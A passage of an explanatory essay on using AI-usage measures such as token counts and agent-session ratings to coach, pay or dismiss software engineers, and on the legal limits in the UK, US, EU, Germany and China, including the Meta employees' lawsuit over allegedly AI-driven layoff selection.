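Colleagues can also game a structured review by trading favourable answers, especially if they expect layoffs. Asking for examples makes this harder, because inventing a fault that someone caught is riskier than calling them a strong performer. The reviews also take time. If five people spend an hour on each one, a team of 50 engineers needs 250 hours. That is a lot to spend every month, but it is a small burden compared with the harm of dismissing the wrong person.

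### Matching the method to the decision

Redundancy decisions call for much stronger evidence than coaching does, because a mistake means someone loses their job. A mistake in coaching leads to an awkward conversation, and the engineer can correct it on the spot.

| Method | Coaching | Pay | Hiring | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line attribution | Good for finding sessions to discuss | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
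| Estimated hours and code scores | Some use, with the engineer's explanation | Unsuitable for individuals | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
| Rework, incidents and review time | Good | One part of a yearly review | Rarely available | Supporting evidence, case by case |
| Baseline comparison | Good with a few tasks | Too expensive | Possible as a short test | Only for very large gaps |
| Work sample with an agent | Good | Weak | Best choice | Supporting evidence, on the firm's own code |
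| Structured judgement | Good | Best choice | Useful for interviews | Best choice, with written examples |

Using one system for both coaching and dismissal can make it less useful for coaching. Engineers will admit that they didn't understand an agent's change if they expect help, but are unlikely to if the admission could put them on a redundancy list. An industry report described in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Has Outpaced How Companies Measure Developer Productivity, Report Finds* recommends that firms keep data for improvement separate from performance evaluation. It found that managers were nearly four times as likely as frontline developers to have no concerns about how firms would use AI productivity data.

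Before comparing people for redundancy, the firm also needs to decide which work it will still have. An engineer may have an excellent record on a product that is about to close, and a less impressive colleague may be the only person who can run the billing system. Structured judgement can then often identify people the firm clearly can't do without and sometimes a few who add very little. It will seldom distinguish between two engineers in the middle. More precise scores won't help, and the firm would do better to admit that it can't tell them apart and ask whether either would like to leave.

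## Legal limits on choosing whom to dismiss by such measures

If neither engineer wants to leave, the firm has to choose, and in many countries it must be able to justify its choice to a court or tribunal. A firm that needs fewer engineers has to show that its need has fallen and that it chose fairly among them, while a firm that dismisses an engineer for poor performance has to show that the engineer is bad at the job, usually after giving them a chance to improve. A low score for AI use doesn't prove that the firm needs fewer engineers, that it chose fairly, or that the engineer is bad at the job.

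### Redundancy in the United Kingdom

Section 139 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 defines redundancy as dismissal wholly or mainly due to a closure or to a fall, or an expected fall, in the business's need "for employees to carry out work of a particular kind". Because the test is the need for employees, engineers can be redundant at a growing company that produces more code than ever, if agents take over work that people used to do and the company needs fewer employees for it.

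Redundancy is one of five potentially fair reasons for dismissal under section 98 of the same Act. Capability and conduct are two of the others. The tribunal then decides whether the employer acted reasonably. Most employees need two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. This falls to six months on 1 January 2027.

Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, sets out the usual steps. The employer first identifies the pool of employees from which it will choose, normally everyone who does similar work. It scores them on criteria that are as objective as possible, such as standard of work, skills and disciplinary record. Attendance can count, but not absences related to disability, pregnancy or maternity. The employer also consults each person at risk before deciding, and looks for other jobs they could do. If it proposes 20 or more redundancies at one site within 90 days,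 it must also consult a union or elected representatives. This consultation must start at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if there are 100 or more redundancies.

Suppose a firm scores its 40 engineers by their AI use over the past year, dismisses the lowest four and hires four people who use AI more. It will struggle to call the dismissals redundancies because it still needs 40 engineers. It might argue that directing AI agents is a different kind of work. In *Murphy v Epsom College* (1984), the Court of Appeal accepted that a college had made a plumber redundant when it replaced him with a heating technician who had wider skills. But engineers who build the same billing features with a different tool still seem to be doing the same kind of work.

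The firm would then probably have to rely on capability as its reason for dismissal. The Acas code on disciplinary procedures covers poor performance but not redundancy. Under the code, an employer should explain the problem, hold a meeting, allow time for improvement and offer an appeal. The firm would also need to show that low AI use made the engineers' work worse. Refusing a reasonable instruction to use an agent could be misconduct, but using an agent less than colleagues do is not a refusal.

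If the firm needs only 36 engineers, redundancy is the right reason for dismissal, and the AI score becomes a way of choosing whom to dismiss. In *British Aerospace v Green* (1995), the Court of Appeal discouraged tribunals from re-marking an employer's scores in detail, so a mediocre measure could survive a legal challenge if the firm applied it honestly and consistently. But the measure must have some relation to the work the firm is keeping. An employer that had called token counts "deeply flawed", as Amazon has, would find them awkward to defend.

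Discrimination law is a more serious obstacle. An engineer who uses 60 million tokens a month but spends half the year on maternity leave would total 360 million for the year, less than a colleague who used 31 million a month all year. Dividing by months worked corrects that error, but it doesn't help someone whose disability slows their work, or who returned from leave to tools that everyone else had been practising with for six months.

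### The United States and the Meta employees' suit

A US firm would have to justify much less. Employment there is mostly at will, so an employer can dismiss someone for a bad reason or for none, unless a law or contract forbids it. Montana is the main exception. In other states, a firm could generally choose whom to dismiss by token count, without having to show that it needed fewer engineers.

US federal law prohibits employers from deliberately discriminating on grounds such as sex, race, age and disability when choosing whom to dismiss. It also prohibits disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking rule disproportionately harms a protected group and the employer can't justify it. Federal agencies have retreated from enforcing disparate-impact rules since an executive order in April 2025, but workers can still sue. Under the Family and Medical Leave Act, an employer can't count protected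 leave against someone, though it can lay off a person on leave whom it would have laid off anyway.

Both parts of that leave rule are at issue in the case that the 26 current and former employees filed against Meta on 13 July 2026. Their complaint, as quoted by Ars Technica, alleges that Meta drew up its layoff list using AI systems instead of "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work". According to *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026), the systems allegedly included an internal assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained on employees' messages and documents, dashboards of token use, and productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, mouse activity and screen content.

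The plaintiffs say that Meta didn't pause these systems for people on leave, so their scores fell while they were away. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that eight of the plaintiffs are women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave and four are men who had taken parental leave. One man alleges that a manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected for layoff. That claim, if true, would be damaging to Meta whether or not software was involved.

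All 26 plaintiffs had taken, requested or received approval for protected leave in the previous 24 months, according to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*. This doesn't show that Meta selected such people disproportionately. If, hypothetically, a tenth of its staff had taken leave in that period, a layoff of 8,000 people that ignored leave would have included about 800 of them. The plaintiffs need the selection rates for people who did and didn't take leave, and Meta has those records.

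Meta denies the claims. Linh Doan, one of its human resources directors, said in a court declaration that business leaders made the selections using job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. Meta also denies considering AI usage when choosing people for layoffs or reviewing their performance (Wiessner, *Meta employees' lawsuit*).

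Both sides could be partly right. If AI use had affected the performance ratings, it could have influenced the layoff list without anyone looking at a dashboard. But Meta announced its now-abandoned usage criterion for 2026 reviews and made the layoffs in May, so many of the ratings may have predated it. The law firm Holland & Hart sensibly advises other employers to find out what their "neutral" metrics actually measure.

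Judge William Orrick refused an emergency order on 17 July. He found "serious questions going to the merits", but the plaintiffs could not rebut Meta's account because, he wrote, "they were not in the rooms where it happened". He also held that an arbitrator could later compensate them for most of their losses, including pay, health cover and shares. But four plaintiffs on visas sponsored by Meta would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* quotes him as calling this harm "likely" irreparable. He ordered Meta to explain why it had chosen these four.

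At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the plaintiffs were also unlikely to win a longer-lasting injunction (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). He was not persuaded that they would probably succeed, and thought the dispute better suited to arbitration, where they can ask for an independent audit of the layoffs. The employees had signed arbitration agreements and had already started arbitration. In his view, the arbitrations would need to test whether Meta's witnesses were credible (Black, 2026, *Wave of the Future*).

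Arbitration is confidential, so the evidence may never become public. If one employee proves that a dashboard affected the layoffs, the next may have to prove it again from scratch. The case has therefore established very little so far about whether Meta used AI scores or whether US employers may legally use them.

### Evaluation software in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, or to make decisions about promoting or dismissing them. Systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow preparatory task, are exempt unless they profile people. Software that reads an engineer's agent sessions and rates their judgement would almost certainly be high-risk.

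An employer using such a system will have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers and their representatives before switching it on. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027.

A plain token count probably isn't an AI system under the Act, which defines such systems by their ability to infer how to produce an output and excludes software that only follows rules set by people. Adding up tokens involves no inference, even though an AI produced them. Oddly, an employer could therefore escape the Act by using a cruder measure. The Act would be more likely to apply if the employer fed the count into a model that predicted who was dispensable.

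The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it covers decisions made by simple arithmetic as well as by AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as dismissal does. A program that dismissed everyone who used fewer than 10 million tokens would clearly be making such a decision. Exceptions such as explicit consent exist, but the person can then still demand human review.

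Having a manager sign the list may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a ranking that managers almost never change. The GDPR also limits the use of data for new purposes, so a firm that collected token records to check its AI bills can't assume it may use them to choose whom to dismiss.

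Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer with a works council, which employees elect to represent them, needs its agreement before introducing technology "intended" to monitor behaviour or performance. Cornelißen explains that the Federal Labour Court applies this to any technology objectively suited to such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A dashboard showing each person's token use seems to qualify easily. If the employer and the works council can't agree, a conciliation board decides, so the council doesn't have an absolute veto.

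The works council's right depends on what data the employer can see. In January 2024, Hamburg's labour court rejected a works council's claim about employees' use of ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer had no access to the data.

| Rule | Token total for each engineer | AI that rates each engineer's work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Probably not covered | Covered from 2 December 2027 |
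| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered if the total effectively decides | Covered if the rating effectively decides |
| German works council's agreement | Required | Required |

When Germany's Protection Against Dismissal Act applies, an employer making redundancies must choose among comparable employees by length of service, age, dependants and severe disability. It can exempt people whose knowledge, skills or performance it has a legitimate interest in keeping. A firm could use evidence of an engineer's contribution to argue for such an exemption, but it couldn't rank everyone by AI use and dismiss the bottom tenth. It must also hear the works council before each dismissal, or the dismissal is void.

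### Chinese decisions on replacement by AI

Chinese employers have tried the more direct argument that AI has taken over the job. Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law allows dismissal with notice after a "major change in objective circumstances" that makes the contract impossible to perform, if employer and employee can't agree on new terms.

Beijing's Human Resources and Social Security Bureau included a dispute over a worker replaced by AI in its model arbitration cases for 2025. A technology company had employed the worker, named Liu, to collect map data by hand, then switched to automated collection using AI, closed the team and ended Liu's contract. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice in response to competition, not an unforeseeable outside event. In their view, the company had passed the risk of ordinary technical change on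 to the worker.

Hangzhou's Intermediate People's Court publicised a similar case in April 2026. A technology company said AI could do the work of Zhou, a quality-assurance supervisor, and offered him another post that would cut his monthly pay from 25,000 yuan to 15,000. Zhou refused and the company dismissed him. The court held that AI's lower cost didn't make the contract impossible to perform, and that a job with a 40% pay cut wasn't a reasonable alternative.

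These decisions don't ban replacing people with AI. They aren't formally binding on other courts, and Article 41 allows mass layoffs because of major technological innovation if the employer first tries changing contracts, consults staff and reports its plan to the authorities. Neither case concerned how to choose between engineers. Under Article 40, an employer that called an engineer incompetent because of a low AI score would have to provide training or another post before dismissing them.

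### What an employer would need to show

The most useful document for showing a reduced need for staff is probably one written before anyone listed whom to dismiss. It would state which work had decreased or soon would, and why the firm expected that fewer people could handle the rest. A 200% rise in code wouldn't show that fewer people were needed if the review queue had grown just as fast. Records of AI agents completing the billing team's routine tasks, with no extra work for reviewers, would be much better evidence. A US employer generally doesn't have to prove a reduced need, but it should still record its reason, because a court may suspect discrimination if the explanation changes later.

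The firm would then need to base its criteria on the work that remains. If it is keeping an old billing system, it could score people on whether they can diagnose faults in it, citing incidents they handled as evidence. Each engineer should see the score and be able to correct it before the decision is final. The firm also has much better evidence of human judgement if a manager can explain why one person ranked above another, and sometimes changes the order, than if a manager only signs the ranking.

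Before dismissing anyone, the firm should compare selection rates for legally protected groups. Suppose 20 of its 200 engineers took protected leave last year, and it plans to dismiss 20 people. Random selection would include about two leave-takers on average, four or more about 12% of the time, and six or more less than 1% of the time. The firm would need to explain why it had selected six, but selecting only two wouldn't prove that it had treated them fairly.

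None of these legal systems has a special category for an engineer who only prompts. If the firm believes that someone passes on code without understanding it, it needs specific examples and a record of what happened after a manager raised the problem. These are evidence of poor performance and could also support a low score in a genuine redundancy, but they can't show that the firm needs fewer engineers.
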